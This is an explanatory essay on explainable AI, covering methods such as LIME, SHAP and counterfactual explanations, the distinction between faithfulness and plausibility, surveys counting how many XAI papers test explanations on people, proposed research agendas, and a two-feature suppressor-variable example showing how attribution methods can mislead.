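# Explainable AI: the criticism that it lacks clear goals and neglects its users

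## What explainable AI offers, and the two complaints against it

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that give people information about how an AI model behaves or why it produced a particular output. The idea predates the name. Expert systems, which reasoned by chaining together rules, could print the chain they had followed, and researchers in the 1980s worked on turning these printouts into explanations. Most current work concerns machine learning, where models learn their rules from data instead of having people write them. The field has grown quickly since 2016, and for most of that time it has faced two complaints. Critics say that papers rarely define the problem an explanation should solve, and that researchers rarely study what people do with the explanations they get.

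A bank might use a model to score loan applications. The model takes in features (input variables) such as income, existing debt and the number of missed payments, and estimates the chance that the applicant will repay. The bank lends if the estimate is 50% or more. If the model is a large neural network, the bank's staff could inspect the inputs, the estimate and every number in between, but there may be millions of those numbers, and hardly any of them means something on its own. Such a model is called a black box. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) add in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that the label depends on the person as well as the model, since a network that its developer can follow may still be opaque to a loan officer or a customer.

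### Four explanations of one refusal

An applicant who earns £30,000 gets an estimate of 40%, and the bank turns her down. A feature attribution would give each feature a score for its importance to that result: her missed payments pulled the estimate down a lot, her income pulled it down somewhat less, her long-standing account pushed it up a little. (When the input is an image, the features are pixels, and researchers usually draw the scores as a heat map over the picture, a saliency map.)

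A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the application that would have changed the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have received it with £45,000. Their ideal is the smallest such change, but several different changes would usually work, and they suggest offering a range because the applicant may be unable to make the smallest one. The bank can give this kind of explanation without describing how the model works internally, because it describes how the decision depends on facts about the applicant.

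The bank could also show her the past applicants whom the model treats as most like her, say three people who borrowed and defaulted. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes one way to find them, which is to look up the known cases whose internal representations in the network are closest to hers. Doctors do something similar when they cite case studies to support a treatment.

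All of these are post-hoc explanations, computed after the model has been trained. The alternative is an interpretable model, one simple enough to read directly. If the bank had used a short decision tree, the explanation would be the branch that her application followed: more than two missed payments, income under £35,000, refuse. Commercial credit scoring is partly like this. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, gives interpretability as a reason for building its models with logistic regression, which adds up a weighted contribution from each feature. He also warns that a very deep tree or a linear model with a huge number of features can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The literature often blurs the line between explaining a black box and designing a readable model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of readable models, complains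 that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about one and sometimes about the other.

### How LIME and SHAP produce their scores

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a feature attribution method under the name LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). Their idea was that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. For the refused application the procedure goes roughly like this:

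1. Make several thousand copies of the application and alter some of the entries in each.
2. Ask the model to score every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks the further it lies from the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted copies, allow it only a handful of features, and read off its coefficients. Those are the scores.

LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). Here f is the bank's model, L measures how badly g imitates f on the copies, π is the closeness weighting, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The method doesn't need access to the inside of f, so it works on any model. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of the test posts, yet the explanation of one prediction gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to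 either subject. Ribeiro and colleagues also concede that if f bends sharply even close to the case in question, no linear model will match it there.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) treat the features as the team and the difference between the model's prediction for a particular case and its average prediction as the winnings.

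Pretend that the loan model has only two features and that its average estimate over all applicants is 70%. Our applicant got 40%, so there are 30 points to hand out. Start from the average and add what the model knows about her, one feature at a time. Her income alone brings the estimate to 60%, and adding her missed payments brings it to 40%, so in this order income costs her 10 points and missed payments 20. Now go the other way round. Her missed payments alone bring the estimate to 55%, and income takes off the remaining 15. The two orders disagree because each feature matters more or less depending on what the model already knows. SHAP averages them: −12.5 for income and −17.5 for missed payments, which add up to the 30 points. With M features the score for feature i is

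φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where v(S) is the expected prediction given only the features in the set S, and the sum runs over every set that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so programs estimate the sum from samples. v(S) is also hard to compute, because most models cannot score an application with blanks in it. A common shortcut fills the blanks with values from other applicants, as if the features were independent. Income and debt tend to rise together, so some of the resulting applications are implausible. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, consider this a serious problem for most uses of XAI, because models that fit the same data equally well can give different predictions for inputs unlike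 any in that data.

A uniqueness proof sets SHAP apart. Lundberg and Lee show that only one way of adding up feature scores meets three conditions: the scores sum to the prediction, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME's scores have the same additive form, but its usual weighting breaks at least one of these conditions. A different weighting turns the same regression into an estimate of the SHAP values. The proof depends on a prior decision about what leaving a feature out means, and it doesn't show whether dividing a prediction among features helps a refused applicant.

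### Faithfulness

LIME and SHAP both explain a model through a simpler substitute, which may not match it well. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model does. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Suppose the bank's letter cites missed payments, but the model relied on the applicant's postcode. The letter is plausible but unfaithful, and she may spend a year paying bills on time without improving her chances.

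Nobody can look up a model's true reasoning and compare, so researchers test for faithfulness indirectly. Jacovi and Goldberg sort the tests by the assumptions underneath them, none of which they endorse:

- Two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way. A method that explains the two differently therefore fails.
- A model reasons alike about similar inputs with similar results. Two nearly identical refused applicants should then get nearly identical explanations.
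- Some features matter more than others, and each contributes independently. Deleting the top-scoring ones should then change the prediction.

Any explanation that simplifies a model will be wrong somewhere, so critics can always find a counterexample. Some researchers would therefore rather measure faithfulness by degree, for a given task or kind of input. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open problem, because the conclusions of different tests can vary with the task and the model.

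An explanation can help people without being faithful to how the model reached its answer, so usefulness and faithfulness need separate evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with a thought experiment about a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with the highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers. Yet the highlights carry no information about how the model reached any of those answers.

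### Why the field grew after 2016

In August 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, published a call for proposals titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. The agency wanted techniques that let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. By end users it meant people who depend on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst who must decide which of an algorithm's recommendations to pursue. DARPA assumed that the most accurate models tend to be the least explainable, and wanted a range of techniques along that trade-off.

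The programme began in May 2017 and ran for four years, with 11 teams building systems and another working on the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, write that the way to assess an explanation is by how it aids its users, which calls for experiments that measure their satisfaction, their understanding of the system, their performance and their trust. On paper, then, the field's best-known funder had both a goal and a user. (The goal does bundle several things together. An analyst might trust a system appropriately, from its track record, without understanding it at all.)

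Data protection law also encouraged work on explainable AI. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, and many researchers read it as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, though Wachter and colleagues deny that it contains a binding one. Afroogh and colleagues credit the DARPA programme and the GDPR with turning a scattered interest into a research field. That interest was already sizeable, since Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, counted more than 20,000 publications related to interpretability from the preceding five years.

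### The complaint about goals

Lipton noticed that papers repeatedly called models interpretable without defining the word. His reading of the literature suggested that the word had no agreed meaning, rather than a shared one that no one had written down. People who sought interpretability variously wanted grounds for trust, clues about causes, assurance that a model would hold up in new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, or a check on fairness.

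These goals can differ in what they require. If trusting the loan model only means expecting it to be accurate, a good record on past loans is enough and an explanation adds nothing. But that record is little help if trust means confidence that the model does not discriminate. Goals can also conflict. Lipton points out that a borrower can improve her debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit and spending as before. An explanation that reveals this helps her but makes the score a less reliable predictor of who will repay. Freiesleben and König find a similar conflict within a single method, counterfactual explanation. Learning that she would have got the loan if she were younger doesn't help an applicant who wants to get it next year, but she needs that counterfactual if she wants to contest the decision as age discrimination.

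Lipton does see a common thread, which is that people ask for explanations when what a model was optimised for, usually few errors on test data, differs from what they care about. His example is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Those patients had died less often because they had received more aggressive treatment, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given them low priority. Doshi-Velez and Kim similarly argue that the need for explanation comes from an incomplete statement of the problem, and infer that some systems, such as machines that sort post by postal code, need no explanation.

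Lipton asks only that anyone making a claim about interpretability specify a definition, and that anyone offering a post-hoc explanation state its objective and show evidence that the explanation meets it. Seven years later, Freiesleben and König were still complaining about new techniques with no stated purpose. They reject the reply that knowledge is purpose enough, arguing that without an accepted definition of explainability, only a practical purpose connects a technique to the real world. As late as 2026, Afroogh and colleagues found no agreement on whom XAI is for, what it should achieve or how to measure its success.

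### The complaint about users

Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that evaluation rested largely on "you'll know it when you see it". They saw some sense in this, since people are the right judges. But intuition cannot rank two methods or show that what works for one task will work for another, so they asked for evidence and described three levels of it.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with experts doing the real task, such as loan officers deciding on actual files with and without the explanation. Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simplified task. Volunteers might see an application and an explanation, then predict the model's answer or say what change to the application would reverse it. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a measurable stand-in for quality, such as the number of branches in a decision tree, and improves that.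 This is the cheapest level, and it is most appropriate when earlier experiments with people have shown that the stand-in tracks something they benefit from.

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, argued more bluntly that most AI researchers were building explanations for themselves, a claim they based on a quick scan of a workshop's reading list. They compared this to the software designer Alan Cooper's complaint that software was bad because programmers designed it for themselves, which he likened to inmates running the asylum. The people who understand a model best are poor judges of what someone new to it needs explained. Miller and his colleagues wanted the field to borrow from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and to focus its evaluations more on people than on technology. They made an exception for Ribeiro and colleagues, who had tested LIME on human subjects,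 and called their work remarkable.

These criticisms don't imply that every paper needs a user study (an evaluation in which people receive explanations and researchers measure what they do or judge). Miller and colleagues explicitly do not advocate this, and they accept stand-in measures for methods at an early stage. Freiesleben and König go further and call the demand a misconception. They argue that what counts as an explanation is a conceptual question, and that without a theory to narrow the candidates, researchers would have an unlimited number to test on people. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest matching the type of evaluation to the claim, which fits both positions. A researcher who claims only to have found a shorter decision tree of equal accuracy doesn't need to test it on people, but one who claims that loan officers will catch more of the model's mistakes needs to test that with loan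 officers.

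## What XAI papers define and test: four counts and the agendas drawn from them

Both complaints about XAI are partly claims about numbers, so counting papers is one way to check them. At least four groups have done so since 2017. The share of papers they found to include tests on people ranges from 0.7% to 29% because the groups counted different things.

### The four counts

Miller and colleagues scanned 23 items listed on the website of a 2017 workshop, whose organisers had asked the community to send in related papers. One was a survey of cognitive science and five were not about explanation, which left 17. Eleven of those cited no experimental research on how people explain things. Three of the 17 were reviews or position papers with nothing to evaluate, and four of the other 14 had evaluated their explanations with data on human behaviour. Miller and colleagues offered the scan as an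 illustration, and 14 papers can't support much more than that.

In a larger review, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) searched the titles of papers at twelve big computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for words starting with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". They found 606 papers and narrowed them by hand to 312 that introduced an XAI method. A third of the 312 relied on anecdote alone, usually a few examples in which the explanation looked sensible. Some quantitative test appeared in 58%. User studies appeared in 22%, and 23% of those, or about 16 papers, used experts in the relevant field. Over the period, reliance on anecdote fell and quantitative tests became slightly more common, but the share of papers with user studies stayed at around 20%.

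A quantitative test can still be weak. Nauta and colleagues sorted the tests by twelve properties that a good explanation might have, and found that most papers with such tests measured only one or two. When a paper measured just one, it was often coherence, meaning agreement with what people already believe. Coherence in this sense is the same as plausibility, so measuring it doesn't show whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

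Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, cast the widest net. With a librarian's help they searched Scopus, a large database of research papers, for titles and abstracts that mention XAI or a near equivalent such as "interpretable machine learning", and got 18,254 papers. They then repeated the search but also required a phrase like "user evaluation" or "human experiment". That left 253. Three people scored each of these, and the group set 16 aside as off topic and found a human study of some kind in 128 of the other 237. Dividing 128 by 18,254 gives 0.7%. (Suh and colleagues also write that none of the 23 papers in the 2017 scan included any empirical testing, but the paper-by-paper scores in that scan contradict them.)

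In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to pick out 617 explainability papers from recent years of ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR, and to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claims. Based on its answers, 77% of the papers mainly proposed a new method, and 11% contained a formal definition of explainability or interpretability. 56% reported tests of faithfulness, while 11% reported a user study.

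To check the model, the researchers drew 25 paper-question pairs at random and answered them by hand. They agreed with the model on 22 (88%). With a sample that small, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%, and since there were 20 questions, each was checked only about once. This uncertainty matters most for rare features. If the model wrongly reported a user study in 5% of the papers without one, about two fifths of the user studies it reported would not exist. The share of papers in which it reported a user study hardly varies between conferences (9% to 11%), but a consistent error could also produce similar shares.

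### Why 0.7%, 11% and 20% can all be right

| Count | Papers counted | How the researchers found human tests | Share with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 14 items on a workshop's reading list | Reading | 29% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers that introduce a method, from twelve conferences | Reading | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 explainability papers from three machine learning conferences | Language model | 11% |
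| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers in Scopus | Phrases in titles and abstracts, then reading | 0.7% |

Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduce a method, while Moshkovitz and colleagues counted all papers on the subject, but this difference can't explain much of the gap between 22% and 11%. Even if every user study in the newer, broader count belonged to a paper with a new method, the share among such papers would be 14%.

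The choice of conference seems to matter more. The older count, by Nauta and colleagues, covers twelve conferences, including CVPR, on computer vision, and ACL, on language. Moshkovitz and colleagues also applied their 20 questions to small sets of 2025 papers from those two, and found user studies in 19% and 20% of them, almost the same share as in the older count. Formal definitions were scarcer, at 0% and 4%. Neither group looked at conferences on human-computer interaction, where, as Moshkovitz and colleagues point out, user studies are more common.

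The 0.7% is effectively a minimum, and the true share could be much higher, because Suh and colleagues did not score the 18,001 papers that the second Scopus search left out. That search looked for a word such as "human" or "user" closely followed by one such as "evaluation", "trial" or "feedback", but "study" wasn't on the list. It would miss an abstract that mentions "a user study with 40 radiologists" unless another phrase in the abstract matched. It would also miss any paper that describes its experiment only in the body of the text.

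They anticipate an objection like this and reply that even a tenfold error would leave the figure at 7%. That arithmetic is right, but nothing in the method limits the error to a factor of ten. A share of 11% would require about 2,000 papers with human studies, about 16 times as many as they found, and that isn't obviously too many for a search to miss when it leaves out the phrase "user study". Reading a random sample of 200 unflagged papers would give the share to within a few percentage points.

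Of the on-topic papers that the same filter flagged, 54% did test people, because authors who write "user evaluation" in an abstract have often carried one out. That share therefore can't stand for the whole field either. More surprisingly, the other 46% didn't test people. Some of those papers only compared explanations with labels that people had produced earlier, and others argued that a method explainable by design needs no test.

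It is also somewhat unclear which papers belong in the denominator. A chemist who uses feature attributions to find out which molecular properties matter promises end users nothing. Suh and colleagues accept that such work may not need human evaluation and suppose there is little of it, but they didn't count it.

The studies that count as human tests vary greatly in quality. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, 13 don't report how many people took part, and many used a question close to "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" Questions about preference can mislead. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a survey in which 148 people picked the best of three methods' explanations for an image classifier's decisions about animals. Their choices tracked the features they expected to matter. People who looked for an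 elephant's trunk tended to prefer one method, and people who looked for a tiger's stripes tended to prefer another. Such a survey measures plausibility, but it can't show whether the network used the trunk or whether anyone would catch its mistakes.

From these counts, I estimate that roughly 10% to 20% of XAI papers at the main AI conferences test their explanations on people, with no clear sign that the share has grown since 2016. That is low for a field whose papers so often promise to help users. It would be a mistake to base this estimate on the most quoted count.

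The evidence on goals is thinner. The other 11% comes from a question about formal mathematical definitions of interpretability or explainability, and a paper can have a clear purpose without one. Moshkovitz and colleagues themselves say that a problem statement needn't be purely mathematical. According to the same model's answers, 76% of the papers claimed to demonstrate a concrete downstream benefit, such as finding a bug or a spurious correlation. Many papers therefore have an intended use, even if they never define what they are measuring.

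### A survey of 34 people who use the methods

*Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (Srinivas, 2026), a co-author's account of the ICML paper, traces that paper to a 2023 workshop on applications of XAI that attracted few papers about applications. The group wondered whether useful work was going unnoticed in companies and applied fields, so they ran a survey. Of the 43 people who answered, nine had used only interpretable models, so the main analysis covers the other 34. About 71% of these worked in universities and 18% in industry, which makes the survey a weak test of whether useful work was going unnoticed in companies.

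Fifteen of the 34 people did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same number found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users. Eight had not evaluated whether their explanations were correct, and five of those eight expected them to be correct because they matched what they already thought. Only four people had run a user study. Eighteen chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and ten because it was backed by rigorous research. Feature attribution was the most popular type of method, used by 24 people, who named 16 different techniques between them.

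Yet 26 of the 34 said that the method had helped them significantly or moderately. At least seven people therefore found a method helpful while not knowing how to check its explanations. This is less odd for debugging, because a developer who follows a dubious explanation to a real bug can confirm the bug without confirming the explanation. About half the respondents had debugging or model improvement among their goals. Slightly more wanted to enhance trust, a goal that a wrong explanation could meet to everyone's satisfaction.

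Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to answer the survey, which would inflate the three-quarters figure. They add that practitioners sometimes like tools they have misunderstood. This selection could raise or lower the 44.1%, since enthusiasts might know more about checking explanations or might worry less about it.

### What the critics want instead

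Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that the field has worked in the wrong order, developing methods before defining objectives. They describe four challenges that they consider interconnected.

The first challenge is to define more than "explanation" in general. For example, LIME users have to decide how quickly an altered copy's weight falls with its distance from the original input, but it isn't clear what aspect of the explanation this choice should control. The next challenge is to specify which properties an explanation needs for a given use. Faithfulness is usually necessary but may not be enough. A saliency map can correctly mark a lesion on a mammogram but contribute nothing to the diagnosis because the radiologist had already found it.

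They share Doshi-Velez and Kim's view that automatic proxy measures need backing from experiments with people, and they want that backing for each particular task. (A stricter proposal scores an explanation by how much it improves a formally specified decision.) The last challenge is to connect explanations to action. Most methods don't specify who should change what. A developer who dislikes what an explanation reveals can retrain the model, but a doctor usually can't and may instead need a way to impose a rule on it.

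From these challenges they derive a checklist of five points for authors and reviewers. Applied to a method that explains loan decisions, it would go roughly like this:

1. **Definition.** The paper states precisely what it is looking for, such as the smallest feasible change to an application that would reverse a refusal.
2. **Falsifiable claims.** Some experiment could prove the paper wrong. "Loan officers will overturn more mistaken refusals" passes, and "the scores provide insight" doesn't.
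3. **Faithfulness.** The tests fit the stated objective, and a nice-looking picture doesn't count as one.
4. **Application.** The paper describes a real use. "Helps trust" is too vague.
5. **Evaluation in context.** Loan officers or applicants try the method in the setting it is for, or the paper uses a measure that earlier work has tied to that task.

Moshkovitz and colleagues can point to existing papers that meet each criterion, though perhaps not to one that meets them all. Srinivas says that the authors' own papers don't necessarily satisfy the list, and that missing a few points doesn't make a paper bad. He makes an exception for the second point, suggesting that researchers consider dropping claims that nobody could easily refute.

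Freiesleben and König had reached a similar position three years earlier, in an appeal to XAI researchers organised around eight misconceptions. They call XAI "pre-paradigmatic", the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term for a discipline that hasn't yet agreed on its basic assumptions and standards. Their main advice is to start with a method's purpose and choose a benchmark that fits it. If a method is for debugging, researchers should study whether it helps developers debug. If it estimates some property of the data, a simulation can show how accurately it does so. They object to benchmarks that have no such purpose. Comparisons become "advertisement space", they write, when researchers pick a property, optimise their own method for it, and then beat rival methods that were never designed to have it.

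They also want authors to state what they are explaining and what they use to explain it. A method might explain the loan model's prediction, or it might explain why people default. Some disputes about how to sample data come from confusing the two. They also want instructions for reading the output, including what a high score or a score near zero means and when a different technique would be better.

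Freiesleben and König disagree with the checklist's fifth point, which makes tests with users the ideal for any explanation method and validated stand-ins the fallback. They would exempt a method that estimates a well-defined quantity, because speed and accuracy are enough to compare it with other estimators. The field's most popular topic is now explanations in terms of concepts, such as "wing" or "wheel", that a network has supposedly learned. In the ICML count, 31% of papers dealt with them. Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that these papers don't define what a concept is. Freiesleben and König question whether the network contains such concepts at all, since removing a neuron that "represents" wings may hardly affect how well a classifier recognises birds.

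Weber, Johs and colleagues argue in *XAI is in trouble* that the field has four problems: disagreement about the scope of XAI, loose and inconsistent definitions, weak motivations for the research, and limited and inconsistent evaluations. Their list overlaps heavily with the others, but they are more pointed about the causes. They suspect either a lack of scientific rigour or AI researchers' failure to cope with the pitfalls of interdisciplinary work.

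Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023) set out a much longer agenda in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, a manifesto by researchers from computer science, philosophy, psychology and other fields. It lists 27 open problems in nine categories, with ideas for solving each. Some match the complaints above. For instance, Longo and colleagues ask for more human evaluation and cite a survey in which only 36 of 127 works on counterfactual explanations had any. But they open by arguing that XAI research is "alive and useful", and their first two categories are explanations for new types of AI and improvements to current methods. A researcher who wants to publish another technique could find support for it more easily in the manifesto than in the ICML paper.

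Some of the proposed solutions also risk repeating the problems. Studies often recruit too few or unrepresentative participants, so Longo and colleagues suggest adding virtual participants, AI-driven personas that stand in for a wider range of users. Unless studies first show that the personas react to explanations as people do, this would replace one untested assumption about users with another.

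Afroogh and colleagues give the most radical response, which is to stop trying to reform XAI. They argue that further attempts might deepen its confusion. They treat an explanation as a second, simpler model of a black box. If the simpler model matched the black box completely, the black box would be readable and need no explaining, so they conclude that every such explanation must be either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They would rather have qualified experts verify a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, without making any claim about how the system works internally.

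The argument is strongest against explanations meant to capture the whole model. A counterfactual explanation is meant to do much less. It can be exactly right that the applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000, even if the model remains a black box. Freiesleben and König make the related point that each technique describes one aspect of a model and neglects others. The bank could use verification to check whether its forecasts are accurate, but the applicant wouldn't learn from it what to change.

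### Can methods come before foundations?

Moshkovitz and colleagues discuss several objections to their own position. One is that many existing methods are so flawed that building theory on them would be a waste, and researchers should discard them and try something new. They reply that by foundations they mean goals and standards for future methods, rather than theorems about old ones. Another objection is that quick, unrigorous methods can help practitioners now, while foundational work may take years. They call this short-sighted, although their own survey suggests that many people do get some benefit from such methods.

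The objection from the history of machine learning is harder to answer. Deep learning researchers found architectures and training algorithms that worked well before anyone had a theory of why, and that theory is still incomplete. Waiting for it might have delayed them a long time. Perhaps agreed definitions of explanation will likewise emerge from people trying things out.

Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear empirical signal of progress, which XAI lacks. Predictions became measurably more accurate, and researchers agreed on benchmarks, so they could tell a good idea from a bad one without understanding either. In XAI, new methods keep appearing, but nobody can say whether the latest is better. Stefanowski likens this to the "illusion of progress" that the statistician David Hand once saw in research on classifiers. Srinivas isn't sure whether XAI researchers can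 now do anything that would be hard without their tools, or whether they have made quantifiable claims about models that held up.

I find the reply convincing about the field as a whole and less so about individual papers.

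## A classifier with two features, and the case for defining the problem first

Unlike deep learning, XAI has no clear signal of progress, partly because nobody knows the correct explanation of a large network's prediction. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, avoid this problem by using a classifier small enough to solve by hand. One of its two features contains no information about the answer, yet most popular explanation methods attribute importance to both. Haufe and colleagues conclude that researchers should define a correct explanation before designing methods to produce one.

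### A useful feature that says nothing about the target

The example comes from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, a 2014 paper about reading brain activity. The target Z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier has to guess it from two measurements:

X₁ = Z + H₁
X₂ = H₂

H₁ and H₂ are normally distributed noise with mean zero, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and correlation c. X₂ is independent of Z, so a classifier given only X₂ would be right half the time. But X₂ contains information about the noise in X₁, and a classifier given both features can use it to reduce that noise.

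Suppose the classifier subtracts k times X₂ from X₁. It gets

X₁ − kX₂ = Z + (H₁ − kH₂)

The signal is +1 or −1 for every k, so the best k leaves the least noise. The variance of the bracket is s₁² − 2kcs₁s₂ + k²s₂², which is smallest when k = cs₁/s₂. The best weights therefore have the ratio w₂/w₁ = −c·s₁/s₂, and the remaining noise has variance s₁²(1 − c²). Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, show that no other rule, linear or nonlinear, makes fewer errors.

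Suppose the noise variances are 0.8 and 0.5 and the correlation is 0.8. Then k is about 1.01, and if the squared weights must sum to one, the weights are about 0.70 for X₁ and −0.71 for X₂. X₂ has the larger weight in absolute value, although by itself it carries no information about the target. Subtracting X₂ cuts the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.29, which raises accuracy from about 87% to 97%.

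That ranking depends partly on the units. If a researcher first rescales both features to the same spread, X₂'s weight falls to about half of X₁'s, and in this example it can never exceed X₁'s. But X₂'s weight is still not zero unless the two noises are uncorrelated.

Rescaling also doesn't help with single predictions. In a case with X₁ = 0.2 and X₂ = 1.0, X₁ alone gives a 62% chance that Z is +1. But the high value of X₂ suggests that noise pushed X₁ up by about 1, so the underlying signal was probably −1, and the chance of +1 drops below 1%. The classifier's output is 0.14 from X₁ minus 0.71 from X₂, or −0.57, so X₂ contributes five times as much as X₁.

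Statisticians call X₂ a suppressor variable, a feature that carries no information about the target but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. Haufe and colleagues also give a version without leftover noise, in which X₁ = Y − X₂ and the target Y is independent of X₂. The best model adds the two features, each with a weight of 1, and recovers Y exactly. Its output is then independent of X₂, even though X₂ has the same weight as X₁. It isn't obvious whether to say that this model bases its decisions on X₂.

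Suppose a model predicts a disease from age and blood pressure, and the disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so the same reading is more worrying in a 30-year-old than in a 75-year-old. A good model corrects for this by giving age a negative weight. Someone who read that weight as a medical finding would conclude that getting older protects against the disease.

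Haufe and colleagues say that suppressors are common in real data, and give lighting and weather in photographs as further candidates. The two-feature example proves that a method can fail, but it can't show how often this happens or how much suppressors distort explanations in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an earlier simulation study, calls the effect "hard to estimate" and says it probably differs considerably between fields.

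### The statistical association property

Calling X₂'s score a mistake requires a definition of importance. Haufe and colleagues propose a minimal one, the statistical association property, under which a method may give importance to a feature Xⱼ only if Xⱼ and the target Y are not statistically independent. Only X₁ meets this condition.

Wilming and colleagues worked out what popular methods report in the example. Here are several of them applied to the case with X₁ = 0.2 and X₂ = 1.0:

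| Method | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (how fast the output changes with each feature) | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| SHAP, treating the features as independent | 0.14 | −0.71 |
| SHAP, respecting their correlation | −0.21 | −0.37 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from zero | 0.14 | −0.71 |
| Nearest counterfactual | raise to 0.60 | lower to 0.59 |
| Pattern (covariance with the model's output) | 0.91 | 0 |

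LIME's scores are roughly proportional to the gradient because the model it approximates is already linear. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes scores backwards through a network, also reduces to the weights here. Partial dependence plots show how the average output changes as one feature varies, and the plot for X₂ is sloped too.

A few methods give X₂ a score of zero. One averages the model's output over all cases that share a value of X₂, and this average is the same for every value. Shapley values can be zero or non-zero, depending on the value function, which is the rule for how much a set of features is worth. Both versions of SHAP in the table give X₂ a non-zero score. If a set's worth is instead its share of the explained variance, X₂ gets zero when the researcher computes everything from the one trained model, but a non-zero score when the researcher trains a separate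 model for each set.

A defender of SHAP could rightly object that X₂ is informative once X₁ is known, since it lowered the chance of +1 from 62% to below 1%. The property therefore covers one sense of "informative", association with the target when the feature is considered alone. A doctor who asks whether age is linked to a disease often has this sense in mind.

But the property can also exclude features that matter. If the features are two fair coin tosses and the target is 1 when they differ, neither coin alone is associated with the target, although together they determine it. A method with the property would have to score both as unimportant. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, agree that looking at features one at a time is not enough. Haufe and colleagues call the property necessary but not sufficient for the purposes they discuss, but it isn't strictly necessary for one of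 them, discovering genes that cause a disease through a complex interaction. The property works better as a test for false alarms in examples like this one than as a definition of importance.

### Why removal tests reward the error

The most common test of faithfulness removes a feature that an explanation calls important and checks whether the model gets worse. In the example, removing X₂ lowers accuracy from 97% to 87%, even if the researcher retrains the model without it. Shuffling X₂ among the cases lowers accuracy further, to about 81%, because the model then subtracts noise that has nothing to do with the noise in X₁. (Removing or shuffling X₁ leaves it guessing.)

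By this standard, a method that gives X₂ a high score looks faithful, while one that gives it zero seems to have missed something. Researchers who use such tests to choose between methods will therefore tend to favour those that highlight suppressors.

The tests correctly show that the model needs X₂ to reach 97%. But a researcher would be wrong to treat this result as evidence that an explanation is correct for some other purpose, such as telling a doctor which features are linked to a disease. Removal tests and attribution methods both don't distinguish features the model needs from features linked to the disease, so agreement between them adds little.

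### A doctor, an auditor and a borrower

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrated LIME with a model that predicts flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. With this list, they wrote, "a doctor can make an informed decision about whether to trust" the prediction. Now suppose the model predicts the blood pressure disease instead, and the list includes age. The doctor knows that age has no link to the disease and may reject the model, even though it is accurate because it corrects for age.

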